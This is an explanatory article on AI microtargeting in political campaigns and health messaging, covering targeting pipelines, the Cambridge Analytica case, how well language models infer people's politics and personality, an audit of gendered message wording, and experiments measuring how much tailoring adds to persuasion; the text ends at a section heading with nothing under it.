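# AI microtargeting in politics and public health: how automated targeting works, what harm it can do, and what researchers release

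## What AI microtargeting is and how a targeting pipeline fits together

Microtargeting means sending different messages to narrow groups of people, or to single individuals, using data about them. Political campaigns use it to win votes, raise money and get supporters to the polls. Health agencies use similar methods to encourage vaccination. In AI microtargeting, software does some or all of the work, and the messages are usually written by a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can write and converse. One model can draft thousands of versions in the time a copywriter needs for a few, so researchers and governments have asked whether such systems could shift opinion more than older campaigns did. To measure how well a model persuades, researchers often have to build something that a propagandist could use.

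Microtargeting has no widely accepted definition, as Germany's development ministry notes (BMZ, 2024). In *Online Political Microtargeting*, Zuiderveen Borgesius, Möller and colleagues (2025) describe the online form as collecting information about people and using it to show them targeted political advertisements. They quote one company's example of an audience, fathers aged 35 to 44 in Texas who visit websites for gun enthusiasts. *The Complexities of AI for Social Good* defines microtargeting to include both messages aimed at one person through an address or phone number and messages aimed at everyone who shares a religion or a postcode.

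### Choosing the audience, changing the message, holding a conversation

A campaign can do three separate things that writers on microtargeting often treat as one. It can choose who receives a message. In an example from Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, a farmers' party saves money by advertising only to people in rural areas, who may all see the same advert. A campaign can also tailor the message to the reader, for example by telling students about grants and parents about family aid. Or it can offer the reader a chatbot that answers objections and adapts its argument from one reply to the next.

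Gahn and Kruschinski (2026), in *Targeting and/or tailoring⁈*, use "targeting" to mean choosing an audience and "tailoring" to mean changing the content. They examined all 4,760 adverts that six German parties and their top candidates bought on Facebook and Instagram in the last four weeks of the 2021 election campaign. The parties rarely combined the two. Targeting was associated with a significant difference in how often an advert appeared on people's screens, but tailoring was not. How often an advert appears does not show whether it changed anyone's mind, but the result is a reason not to use evidence about one activity to settle a question about the other.

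The effect of personalisation in conversation also has to be tested separately. Kobi Hackenburg tested single written messages and found no significant advantage for the personalised ones. In an interview (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024, *Does political microtargeting with large language models offer persuasive returns?*), he suggested that personal data might matter more over several turns, where a model has more room to use it. But even if a chatbot is very persuasive, tailoring may not be the reason, because the chatbot may argue well with everybody.

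### From direct mail to Facebook

In 1978 the conservative fundraiser Richard Viguerie kept the names of about fifteen million likely donors on three thousand rolls of magnetic tape. His computers picked out the people most likely to respond and printed letters, made to look personal, on single issues such as gun control or the Panama Canal treaties. Hundreds of thousands of recipients sent back cheques for $10 to $25. In *Empire of Direct Mail*, Moriyama (2022) traces the method to two ideas from commercial marketing, "selectivity" and "personalization", which correspond closely to targeting and tailoring.

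Campaigns had less data on ordinary voters. Their main source was the voter file, the official record of who is registered and who voted in which past elections (though not for whom). A 2002 federal law first required US states to keep electronic copies of voting histories, according to *Political Campaigns and Big Data* (Nickerson and Rogers, 2014). Companies that had gathered consumer records for credit ratings and mail-order marketing knew much more about them. Republicans were the first to exploit those records fully, Slate (2012) reported, and Democrats worked to catch up after losing the 2004 presidential election.

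By 2012, campaign analysts were calculating three kinds of score for each citizen. A behaviour score estimates the chance that someone will vote or donate. A support score of 70 means that about 70 of every 100 people with that score would back the candidate, but whether any one of them would is uncertain. A responsiveness score predicts how much campaign contact would change a person's behaviour, and is the hardest of the three to get right. Nickerson, who directed experiments for Barack Obama's 2012 campaign and so had reason to favour these tools, judged with Rogers that the tools could decide a close race but had not transformed campaigning as television did.

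Facebook then made much of this available to anyone with an advertising budget. Advertisers could select people by age, location, gender and interests, or upload a list of known supporters and have Facebook find similar people, known as a "lookalike audience". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), Britain's data protection regulator, found that the Canadian firm AggregateIQ used these standard functions for Vote Leave in the 2016 referendum on EU membership. Donald Trump's campaign that year reportedly tested 175,000 variations of its adverts. Baldwin-Philippi (2019) observes in *Data campaigning* that press accounts treated this as psychological targeting when it was A/B testing, which means showing different versions of an advert to different people and keeping whichever gets the better response.

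### Cambridge Analytica

The best-known case of microtargeting is Cambridge Analytica, the trading name of SCL, a British group of companies. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, built a personality quiz that some 300,000 Facebook users took. The quiz app also collected data about their Facebook friends, and Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. Kogan's company matched the results by name, date of birth and location to SCL's files on about 30 million registered US voters. This gave SCL a predicted personality and party leaning for each of those voters, alongside the usual consumer data. SCL used such scores to find clusters of similar people whom a campaign could reach with adverts.

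The misuse of data is well established, and Facebook paid a £500,000 penalty to the ICO. The regulator examined 700 terabytes of material, much of it seized from SCL, and found little sign of special technology. SCL relied mostly on free, widely used software, and it appeared to exaggerate when it claimed to hold 5,000 data points on each of 230 million Americans. Its models had some success with people whose data was used to build them but were probably much less accurate for anyone else, and SCL's own staff had doubts. The ICO concluded that Kogan's data could not have played a part in the Brexit referendum because it covered US voters. It suspected that some of the data had been used in the 2016 presidential campaign but could not determine which data, or where. Writing in Byline Times (2020), a former member of the parliamentary committee that received these findings called the ICO's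 letter narrow because it left out matters such as reports that the Trump campaign had tried to deter African-American voters.

Nobody has shown that the profiles changed votes. The political scientist Eitan Hersh told the US Senate in May 2018 that he found the idea implausible and that no public evidence supported it, Tufts Now reported. He doubts it partly because campaigns rarely persuade voters at all. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments in general elections and found that adverts, mail, calls and doorstep visits had no discernible effect on people's choice of candidate, a result discussed in The Nation's *What Netflix’s ‘Great Hack’ Gets Wrong About Cambridge Analytica*. Baldwin-Philippi also finds that data has helped campaigns far more in getting supporters to vote or donate than in persuading people.

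There is some evidence that personality targeting can influence people. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* describes a field experiment with over 3.5 million people in which Sandra Matz and colleagues changed what people bought by matching Facebook adverts to their predicted personalities. But purchases are easier to influence than votes. Cambridge Analytica's effect is unproven and was probably small, though not necessarily zero.

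### The five stages, with a flu reminder

A targeting pipeline is linked software that profiles an audience, writes messages for it, delivers them, measures the response and revises the next round. Suppose a town clinic wants more residents to get vaccinated against flu this autumn.

Profiling starts with the age, preferred language, phone number and past vaccinations in the clinic's records. The software sorts patients into groups, such as people over 65 who came last year, parents of small children, and adults who have never had the vaccine, and produces a list with a group beside each name. Political profiles are often just as basic. Votta, Kruschinski and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Parties Target?*, studied adverts from 113 national elections in 95 countries and found that most campaigns relied on simple criteria such as location and demographics.

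In the writing stage, the model receives a description of each group, a sheet of approved facts and an instruction, and writes one message per group. Parents might learn that the clinic opens on Saturdays, while last year's patients might get two lines saying that the new vaccine has arrived. Telling the model the reader's age, gender or other group is called demographic conditioning. A nurse at this clinic checks every text.

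At the delivery stage, a texting service sends the approved messages to the phone numbers, and the clinic logs which message went to which number and when. A political campaign more often gives its message and chosen audience to an advertising platform, whose software determines who actually sees the advert.

To measure the response, the clinic compares the log with its appointment book and estimates how many extra vaccinations each message brought about. It then uses this estimate to revise the campaign. It might reword the text for parents, merge two groups, or send everyone the same reminder if the tailored versions did no better. The clinic then sends the new messages and repeats the cycle. In a fully automated system, software makes these decisions without a nurse reading the results.

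Language models have cut the cost of writing messages more than the cost of any other stage. Scientific American's *Political Ads Tailored to Voters' Personalities Could Transform the Electoral Landscape* notes that targeting market segments by hand used to take extensive funding and knowledge. For their experiment, Hackenburg and Margetts built a web application that inserted each participant's details into a GPT-4 prompt in real time, producing thousands of unique messages. Drafting new versions at the revision stage is just as cheap, and a chatbot can hold conversations that each used to require a human canvasser. Profiling has become cheaper only in part. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) found that an LLM can guess a person's politics from what they write online, but the guess doesn't include the person's phone number or electoral roll entry.

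Delivery and measurement still depend on things a model cannot produce. Most large platforms verify political advertisers and limit the traits they may select, Margetts said in the same interview, and messages must compete with other content for readers' attention. EU law adds further limits. Microtargeting in Germany has changed form under them but has not disappeared, according to *The strategic use of microtargeting* (Repp, 2026). Measurement requires records of what real people did. Nickerson and Rogers argue that campaigns' most valuable information comes from citizens' own behaviour and direct responses. A newcomer with a good model but no list has none of this information.

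### How researchers measure an effect

Suppose the clinic serves a larger town and randomly divides 15,000 patients into three groups of 5,000. One group gets no reminder, another gets a general reminder, and the third gets a reminder tailored to each patient. This is a randomised experiment, and the patients without a reminder are its control group. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in every other respect, so a difference in vaccinations larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the reminders.

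If 40% of the control group come for the vaccine, compared with 43% of people sent a general reminder and 43.5% of people sent a tailored one, the general reminder has an effect of 3 percentage points. The gain from tailoring, which is how much more a tailored message achieves than an untailored one from the same source, is half a point. Experiments on persuasion usually ask people how much they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. In these experiments, an effect in percentage points is the average shift in agreement compared with the control group. An effect of 4 points may mean that everyone moved slightly or that a few people moved a lot, so it doesn't mean that 4% of people changed sides.

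To compare results across different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out the answers are. If opinions on the 100-point scale have an SD of 25 points, a shift of 4 points equals 0.16 SD.

A confidence interval gives the range of effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. The 95% interval for the clinic's general reminder runs from about 1 to 5 points, so the reminder very probably helped. The interval for the gain from tailoring runs from about −1.4 to +2.4 points, which includes zero, so the tailored text may have been better, worse or no different. The clinic would need around 150,000 patients in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true gain of half a point, so small gains from tailoring are hard to confirm or rule out.

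The choice of comparison matters as much as sample size. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts randomly assigned people to a control group, the best untailored message, or a message based on either accurate or false details about them. With only a control group and a tailored message, they could not have separated the benefit of tailoring from that of a well-written text.

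The comparison is harder to make outside experiments. Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, tracked the Facebook adverts that thousands of Americans saw before the 2016 election and checked official records of who voted. Turnout was 65.89% among people who had seen adverts meant to discourage voting and 67.75% among those who had not, a gap of 1.86 points or about 0.06 SD. Because advertisers chose who saw the adverts, the researchers reweighted the unexposed group to match the exposed group on 35 characteristics. However, they found no significant difference when they compared the exposed group only with people who had seen no political adverts. The adverts may well have stopped some people from voting, but the evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment of the same size would give.

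### Persuasion and manipulation

A 3-point effect could come from either persuasion or manipulation. Persuasion gives people reasons and evidence they can weigh, while manipulation bypasses their reasoning. If the clinic tells patients with asthma that flu is more dangerous for them, it uses personal data to offer a relevant reason. If it picks out anxious patients and sends them a frightening photograph because frightened people book faster, it uses personal data to exploit their anxiety, even if the photograph is genuine. Many cases fall in between, since a truthful warning can also frighten people.

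One possible test of whether influence is fair is whether a message would still work if its readers knew why they had received it. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) came close to trying this in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*. In three studies, they showed people political adverts matched to their personality, with and without a pop-up warning, and the matched adverts kept a persuasive advantage despite the warning. A message can therefore pass the test and still exploit a weakness, so disclosure alone cannot show that the influence was fair.

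## How models profile an audience and adapt a message to it

A targeting pipeline can take its profile of a reader from existing records, as the clinic does, or infer missing traits from what the reader has written. Models infer party allegiance from text fairly well but personality poorly. To turn the profile into a message, a language model has to predict what would appeal to a person of that age, gender or party. Models are often wrong about what particular groups believe, and when a prompt names the reader's age or gender, some of their changes to the message follow stereotypes.

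### Inferring politics from everyday writing

People reveal their politics in posts about other subjects. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* measured how much of this a model can detect, using two groups of partisans. One was 3,511 Debate.org users who had named their party and written 22,265 arguments. The other was nearly 2,000 Reddit users, whom the researchers labelled Republican if members of a conservative forum tended to upvote their comments, and Democrat if members of a Democratic forum did. They collected up to 100 recent comments from each person, removed those from the two partisan forums, and joined the rest into one text per forum. To check the labels, five of the researchers guessed the side of 50 commenters, and their majority guess matched the label 92% of the time.

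GPT-4o and a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, produced a party label and a confidence rating from 1 to 5 for each text. The study measures accuracy with F1, which penalises both wrong labels and missed ones. Guessing would score about 0.5 here, and labelling every text correctly would score 1. Because the two parties were almost equally represented, the score is close to the share of correct answers.

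GPT-4o could infer little from a single text, scoring 0.65 on Debate.org and 0.62 on Reddit. The researchers got better results by combining each person's texts, keeping only those on which the model was most confident and taking a majority vote of its predictions. With this method, GPT-4o scored 0.69 on Debate.org and 0.80 on Reddit using only posts on non-political topics. Some of those posts still mentioned politics. When the researchers filtered them more strictly, in a test on half the data, the Reddit score was 0.72.

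On Debate.org, GPT-4o scored 0.74 on arguments about religion and about 0.7 on those about science or health, but posts about sport, music, fashion and films were less revealing. The most revealing words included obvious ones such as "abortion" and "tax", but also "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift". Both parties used some of these words, such as "minimum wage", about equally often, so the model must have used the context as well as the word.

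At an accuracy of 0.80, a campaign that profiled 10,000 such people would assign about 2,000 of them to the wrong party. The error rate among ordinary voters is probably higher, because everyone in the study had declared a party or been active in a partisan forum, and the models could choose only between two answers. The study included no independents or people who ignore politics, who may be the people a campaign most wants to find. On single non-political texts, GPT-4o scored only slightly higher than the best conventional classifiers, with 0.62 and 0.61 on the two sites against their 0.61 and 0.58. But the researchers had to train those classifiers on thousands of labelled texts, while GPT-4o needed only a prompt, so a small campaign with no data scientists can now attempt this kind of profiling.

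### Inferring personality, and inferring without being asked

Personality is harder for models to infer. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (2025), three models used transcripts of real conversations to estimate people's scores on the Big Five, the standard set of personality traits in psychology. The best correlation with the true scores was 0.27, so even the best estimates accounted for only about 7% of the variation between people. The models gave nearly the same estimates each time, so repeating the test would not have revealed the errors. Longer transcripts did not improve accuracy. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) also calls predicting personality from text an unresolved problem.

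The political alignment study cites more favourable results, in which models inferred personality from short open-ended narratives and GPT-4's ratings of public figures agreed closely with human ratings. But a model may have been trained on a great deal of text about a public figure, which isn't true of an ordinary voter. For now, a personality score that a model infers from casual conversation is a weak basis for choosing a message.

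Models also profile people without being told to. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) gave models conversations that contained stereotyped cues about the user but did not state the user's identity. All of the models adjusted their answers to an assumed group, particularly for gender and race. In some cases they kept the assumption even after the user had stated a different gender. A campaign that leaves gender out of its prompts may therefore still send gendered messages if a chatbot holds the conversation.

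### Predicting what a group believes

Knowing that someone is a 60-year-old Republican helps a message writer only if the writer also knows what such people think. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) tested whether language models can predict such opinions. They gave GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the age, sex, education, income, religion and party of 340 Americans and asked each model how each person had answered two vaccine questions in a 2022 survey.

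In the survey, 70% of these people agreed that vaccines are safe, 26% were neutral and 4% disagreed. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that all of them would agree, while Claude predicted that 34% would disagree. The models rarely predicted a neutral answer. GPT-5.4-mini never did, Gemini did for 1% of people and Claude for 5%. All three models were less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats. On the five-point scale, Claude's predictions were off by an average of 1.62 points for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats.

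These mistakes matter for a vaccination campaign because people with no firm view are often the ones most worth reaching, and the models predicted very few of them. A campaign that relied on Claude's predictions would also prepare rebuttals for many sceptics who don't exist. A simple statistical model using the same six facts matched people's real answers better in four of the six comparisons Huang and Lee made, although it had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the same survey. A more formal prompt that put party first brought the predictions of GPT-5.4-mini and Claude closer to people's answers on the other question, about federal oversight of vaccine safety.

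The errors may come partly from how models use what they have learned. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) examined how Mistral-7B, a small open model, internally represents 169 groups defined by two traits at once, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. In parts of the network, the distances between groups roughly matched the differences in their real survey answers. The match was good for combinations of age and party and weakest for combinations of race and religion. Yet the model made little use of this information: when Robbani replaced the whole identity in the prompt with another, the predicted opinions moved by less than 2% of the model's prediction error. This is only one model, and an old one, and the newer models that Huang and Lee tested do respond to party. But it shows that even a detailed description of a reader can have little effect on a model's predictions.

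Models can also react too readily to a description of a person. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven open models answer a 62-item political questionnaire while playing 200,000 invented characters. Descriptions of the characters' jobs, backgrounds and interests were enough to shift the political answers, over a wider range in the larger models. Labelling the characters as right-wing authoritarians moved every model in the expected direction, but labelling them as left-wing libertarians moved three of the four smallest models to the right on economic questions. A campaign that tests its drafts on model-played voters could therefore get a distorted response.

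People who disagree with most of those around them are especially easy for models to miss. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), models summarised 1,000 opinions at a time on public questions, and every model represented minority opinions less well than the rest.

### An audit of messages written for men, women, young and old

The largest direct test of how a reader's demographics affect targeted messages concerns climate and energy. In *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) asked GPT-4o, Llama-3.3 and Mistral-Large-2.1 to write 50-word messages encouraging a described reader to support either clean energy or fossil fuels, which the prompts called "pro-energy".

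In the minimal version, the prompt gave only the reader's gender, one of four age groups and the position to promote. That makes 16 messages per model and 48 in all. The fuller version added one of five US regions and one of 11 themes, such as patriotism or the economy. Two genders, four age groups, five regions and 11 themes make 440 messages per model and 1,320 in all.

For the 48 minimal messages, Islam counted words from nine lists. The "agentic" list includes "confident", "ambitious" and "independent", while the "personal" list includes "home", "children" and "marriage". An odds ratio then compares how much of the listed vocabulary each list supplies in messages to men and to women:

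odds ratio = [(Em + s) ÷ (Tm − Em + s)] ÷ [(Ef + s) ÷ (Tf − Ef + s)]

Em is the number of words from one list in the messages to men, and Tm is the number from all nine lists in those messages. Ef and Tf are the same counts for women, and s is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A ratio above 1 means the list is more prominent in messages to men.

Suppose the messages to men and to women each contain 40 listed words, of which eight are agentic for men and two for women, and s is 0.5. The odds of an agentic word are 8.5 ÷ 32.5, or 0.262, for men and 2.5 ÷ 38.5, or 0.065, for women. The ratio is 4.03, which is also the figure Islam reports for agentic words in GPT-4o. The ratio was 4.20 for Mistral and 1.44 for Llama. Personal words had higher odds in messages to women in all three models, with ratios between 0.40 and 0.44.

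With so few messages, a single word can change these ratios a lot. In the invented example, one more agentic word in the messages to women would cut the ratio to 2.8, and one fewer would raise it to 6.9. Not every word list followed the stereotype. Words about ability were more prominent in GPT-4o's messages to women, and in two of the models "communal" words such as "kind" and "caring" were slightly more prominent in messages to men.

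A deeper problem is that some of the lists include words for the groups themselves. The masculine list contains "man", "guy" and "dude", and the feminine list contains "woman", "lady" and "girl". In the lists used to compare ages, "young" counts as a word for energy and "senior" as a word for frailty. A message that opens by greeting senior women therefore scores as feminine and frail from the greeting alone.

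The age ratios from the minimal messages are unusable. Each is supposed to compare messages for one age group with those for the other three combined, so if messages for some groups have more warm words than average, messages for others must have fewer. The formula therefore cannot produce four ratios as far above 1 as GPT-4o's ratios for warmth, which are 1.54, 4.50, 12.12 and 6.27. The text also describes seniors as having the highest warmth ratios, but in the table people aged 45 to 64 have higher ones in all three models.

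### The Persuasion Bias Index

For the 1,320 fuller messages, Islam built a score called the Persuasion Bias Index, meant to capture how forcefully a message is phrased:

index = agency + certainty + 0.1 × imperatives

The agency score is the number of high-agency verbs minus the number of low-agency verbs, divided by the total of both. The verbs come from an existing word list that rates how much control a verb gives its subject. The certainty score uses the same formula, with words such as "will" and "must" in place of high-agency verbs and hedges such as "might", "could" and "can" in place of low-agency verbs. Both scores run from −1 to 1. Imperatives are commands such as "join us".

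One of GPT-4o's clean-energy messages to men aged 18 to 24 has an agency score of 0.33. Two high-agency verbs and one low-agency verb would give that score, since (2 − 1) ÷ (2 + 1) ≈ 0.33. The message contains "will" and no hedge, so its certainty score is 1. Its two imperatives add 0.2, for an index of 1.53. A message to women over 65 scores −1 for agency and −1 for certainty, and its two imperatives add 0.2, for an index of −1.8.

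The table gives the averages for the 220 messages that each model wrote for women and the 220 it wrote for men. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if gender made no difference.

| Model | Index, women | Index, men | p | Certainty, women | Certainty, men | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.0017 | −0.19 | −0.06 | 0.0003 |
| Llama-3.3 | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.034 | −0.32 | −0.18 | 0.0025 |
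| Mistral-Large-2.1 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.41 | −0.26 | −0.14 | 0.0035 |

By this measure, GPT-4o and Llama wrote more forcefully to men, while Mistral's gap could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o's gap is about 0.3 standard deviations of the variation between messages, so its messages to men and women overlap heavily. The difference in certainty appears in all three models. GPT-4o's certainty averages match what would result if hedged messages outnumbered certain ones by 41 among the 220 written to women and by 14 among the 220 written to men.

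The other components don't support a general claim that models address men more forcefully. Only GPT-4o used significantly more high-agency verbs with men. All three models used slightly more imperatives with women, and the difference was significant for Mistral.

Age had no consistent effect on the index. Average scores were highest for messages to readers aged 45 to 64 with GPT-4o and Llama, and for messages to readers over 65 with Mistral. The paper's abstract reports significantly higher scores for messages to younger readers, but its appendix contradicts this.

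Islam also ran the messages through software that rates formality and emotion. All three models wrote less formally to people aged 18 to 24 than to any older group, the clearest age difference in the audit. Only Llama wrote significantly more formally to women than to men. Its messages about future generations also scored 0.31 for "caring" when addressed to women, against 0.15 for men. Some of the emotion differences are probably due to chance, however. The gender comparison covered 28 emotion categories in three models and two themes, or 168 tests, with 20 messages to each gender in each test. Of these tests, 25 passed the usual significance threshold, compared with about eight expected by chance.

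### What the index leaves out

The components in the printed results do not add up to the index. For GPT-4o's messages to women, agency averages 0.42, certainty −0.19 and imperatives 2.35 per message, which should give an index of 0.47, but the printed index is 0.33. The figures differ because the agency average leaves out messages that contain no verb from the list, while the index counts them as zero. An appendix table that tests whether the index merely tracks positive and negative sentiment lists an agency score for only 298 of GPT-4o's 440 messages. If 149 of the 220 messages to each gender had a score, the printed figures fit exactly.

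The gap is therefore a matter of presentation, not a mistake in the index, but it shows how few messages have an agency score. Mistral has scores for 241 messages, and Llama has them for only 70 of 440. For Llama's other 370 messages, the index consists of certainty and a small bonus for imperatives.

The word counts are also crude. In the example messages, Islam's software scores the noun "issues" in "respiratory issues", apparently because "issues" can also be a verb. It treats "can" as a hedge even in "we can ensure a sustainable world", which most readers would take as encouragement. If "can" is the only relevant word in a message, certainty drops to −1, and replacing it with "will" raises the index by two points, almost nine times GPT-4o's gender gap.

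Some of the messages were also off topic. The prompt defined "pro-energy" as support for oil, gas and coal, but Llama sometimes generated text about personal vitality instead. Messages for women over 65 promised "mobility and reduced fatigue", and messages for young men claimed that pro-energy habits would supercharge their lives. These messages are scored like the others, so the index can reflect differences in topic as well as tone.

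Two conclusions go further than the design allows. Islam writes that adding a theme and region amplifies the differences between groups, but the minimal set was too small to calculate the index, formality and emotion, so there are no scores to compare with those of the fuller messages. The audit also has no messages for a reader of unstated gender, so there is no way to tell whether the models became more assertive with men or more tentative with women.

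Above all, the index counts words and doesn't measure persuasion, as Islam acknowledges. No reader saw the messages, and a hedged message may even persuade better if it seems more honest. The audit shows only that the stated gender affected how much three 2024 models hedged and that the stated age affected how formally they wrote. Newer models may behave differently. The same models may also behave differently if they have to infer the group from a name or dialect, since *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that the choice of cue can change the conclusion.

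### Useful tailoring and stereotyping

Sending different messages to different groups is not wrong in itself. When a clinic tells parents about its Saturday opening, the group trait is relevant to their decision. Adaptation becomes stereotyping when the writer assumes that people have an interest or a weakness because of their group, and chooses what to tell them on that basis. For example, a writer might leave a plain statement of what a policy will do out of the version for women, who have as much use for it as men.

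The audit's messages include both kinds of adaptation, sometimes in the same text. GPT-4o told men over 65 that oil and gas keep heating affordable. That claim is debatable, but heating costs are a relevant concern for someone on a pension. Mistral told women aged 18 to 24 that it is "cool to care" and added a hashtag about being a clean-energy queen. That message also opened with "As young women, we can champion a cleaner future", which falsely implies that a young woman wrote it. Such a falsehood could lead readers to trust the message as coming from one of their own group, and a count of warm and assertive words would not detect it.

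Tailoring a message can also leave less room for useful information. Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, asked GPT-4 to advertise a smartwatch to people with different personalities. For people described as down-to-earth and traditional, it listed health data, calls and payments. For people described as artistic and open to new experiences, it wrote about a "timepiece of art" and said much less about what the watch does. Ten psychology students could tell every time which personality a message was for, so the model had matched the style to the personality. When Xu and colleagues told GPT-4 to mention the same functions in every version, readers' preferences matched their personalities far more consistently. The readers were mostly university-educated people in China.

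The lost detail matters little in a message about a watch, but in a vaccination campaign it could mean that one group learns about side effects while another gets only encouragement. The clinic can guard against this by requiring every version to include the same essential points from its sheet of approved facts and letting the model vary only the order, tone and examples. A nurse can also change only the gender in a prompt and compare the two messages. If the clinic could explain every difference to both patients, the adaptation is probably harmless.

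A system can become more accurate on average by relying on stereotypes. In *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026), giving a model someone's demographic profile brought its answers closer to people's real values on average in five of seven models. The models treated each person as a typical member of their group, which makes answers more accurate for people who resemble the group average but less accurate for those who don't. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) found a similar trade-off in models that process speech. Those that adapted more to the speaker's gender when asked also tended to behave more stereotypically when gender was irrelevant.

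*Alignment by Stereotyping* recommends relying on a person's own history with the system rather than on group labels. For a clinic, knowing that a patient came for the vaccine last year and prefers evening appointments is more useful than knowing that she is a 67-year-old woman. A chatbot could learn as much by asking what worries her. But this remedy for stereotyping requires more personal data, and a stored conversation about health or religion can also reveal her politics.

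## How much tailoring adds to persuasion

An AI message based on wrong guesses about its readers can still persuade them, because a good argument may work on almost anybody. In the largest survey experiments, AI messages and conversations moved political opinions by several percentage points, while tailoring added less than half a point or nothing detectable. Some smaller experiments have found larger gains from tailoring. The results conflict partly because researchers have compared tailored messages with different things, including messages meant for somebody else and arguments from human opponents.

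### Measuring the gain

The total effect of a tailored message has two parts:

tailored − control = (untailored − control) + (tailored − untailored)

The first bracket is how much the writer persuades without knowing anything about the reader, and the second is the gain from tailoring. Both messages have to come from the same writer. If GPT-4 writes the tailored message and a person writes the untailored one, the difference also includes any advantage GPT-4 has as a writer.

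Many experiments instead compare a message matched to the reader with one written for a different kind of person. This comparison adds the harm done by a bad match to the gain from a good one:

matched − mismatched = (matched − untailored) + (untailored − mismatched)

Comparing tailored messages only with wrongly tailored ones can give a badly misleading estimate of how much tailoring adds. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts tested messages about support for NATO. Opinions moved by 5.62 points when GPT-4 tailored the message to the reader's real traits, by 0.96 points when it used false traits, and by 8.37 points when it had no information about the reader. The correctly tailored message therefore did 2.75 points worse than the untailored one, but without the untailored group, tailoring would have appeared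 to add 4.66 points.

### Adverts and other single messages

The best-known early evidence for tailoring is *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024). The researchers ran seven sub-studies with 1,788 participants in total and concluded that personalised messages from ChatGPT had significantly more influence than non-personalised ones. However, six of the seven sub-studies did not include an untailored message. In those six, participants judged messages written for different kinds of people, and the researchers checked whether, for example, extraverts preferred the iPhone advert written for extraverts, which they often did. Of the paper's 33 effects, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. Matching worked most reliably for extraversion and openness to experience, and did not work for agreeableness.

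The seventh sub-study measured a gain. Matz and colleagues invited back 297 people who had already taken a personality test. ChatGPT wrote each of them an advert for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike trainers, both based on whichever of three traits was most unusual in that person. Among people seeing their first Rome advert, those with the personalised version rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than those with a generic one, and said they would pay $117 more for the trip. When the researchers compared each person's own ratings of the two versions, the differences fell to 0.24 points and $58. For the trainers, neither comparison showed a significant difference.

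Matz and colleagues' evidence that tailored messages persuade better than untailored ones comes from one holiday advert. They did not test any of their political messages against an untailored one. They acknowledge that most of their results cannot show whether matching a message to its reader makes it more persuasive or mismatching makes it less so.

Hackenburg and Margetts tested political messages with a larger sample of 8,587 Americans. GPT-4 wrote a message of about 200 words on one of four issues, using up to nine facts about the reader. Across the four issues, tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 points and untailored ones by 6.20. The p-value was 0.226, which implies a 95% interval for the gain from tailoring of roughly −3.6 to +0.8 points. The experiment therefore makes a large gain unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

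The results varied by issue. Untailored messages did significantly better on NATO and on sanctions against China. On digital privacy, tailored messages scored 8.02 points against 6.37 for untailored ones, but chance could easily explain the gap. No message had much effect on support for renewable energy, which was already very high. Each extra fact about a reader given to GPT-4 added an average of 0.13 points, which was not distinguishable from zero, and no single trait was more useful than the others. Readers aged 46 or over responded more to tailored messages than younger readers did, but gender, education, party and religion made no significant difference.

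Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three explanations. The best arguments for a policy may be the same for everyone. GPT-4 may have been wrong about what particular groups believe. Or its messages may have been stereotyped, written as if everyone in a group held the group's most common view. The errors that Huang and Lee found in newer models make the second explanation plausible, but if the first is correct, knowing more about readers would not help much.

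*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from two experiments in May 2024. GPT-4 tried to change the minds of 1,862 Americans about immigration and 1,819 about whether teachers should bring their politics into the classroom. Some participants read a generic message, and others read one based on about a dozen facts about them, such as their occupation, religion and party. A third group had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued for a position. With a fourth group, GPT-4 used motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws on people's own reasons for changing their minds.

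In Argyle and colleagues' experiments, opinions generally moved by 2.5 to 4 points compared with the control groups, though the motivational interviews had no significant effect on immigration. The tailored message did no better than the generic one, but the experiments could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more, so a smaller gain could have gone unnoticed. When the researchers had a model reduce each text to a one-sentence argument, the tailored and generic arguments overlapped heavily, which suggests that tailoring had mainly changed the presentation.

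*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments, with 658 and 642 participants. Participants read six social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities and divided a real ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. Three posts were by human writers and three by GPT-4.5. Each set had one generic post, one tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and one falsely tailored, which was written for somebody quite different. The second experiment found a gain from tailoring, while the first found a penalty for false tailoring. A charity that tailors its appeals using bad data could therefore do worse than one that sends everyone the same text.

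### What the 81.2% in the debate experiment compares

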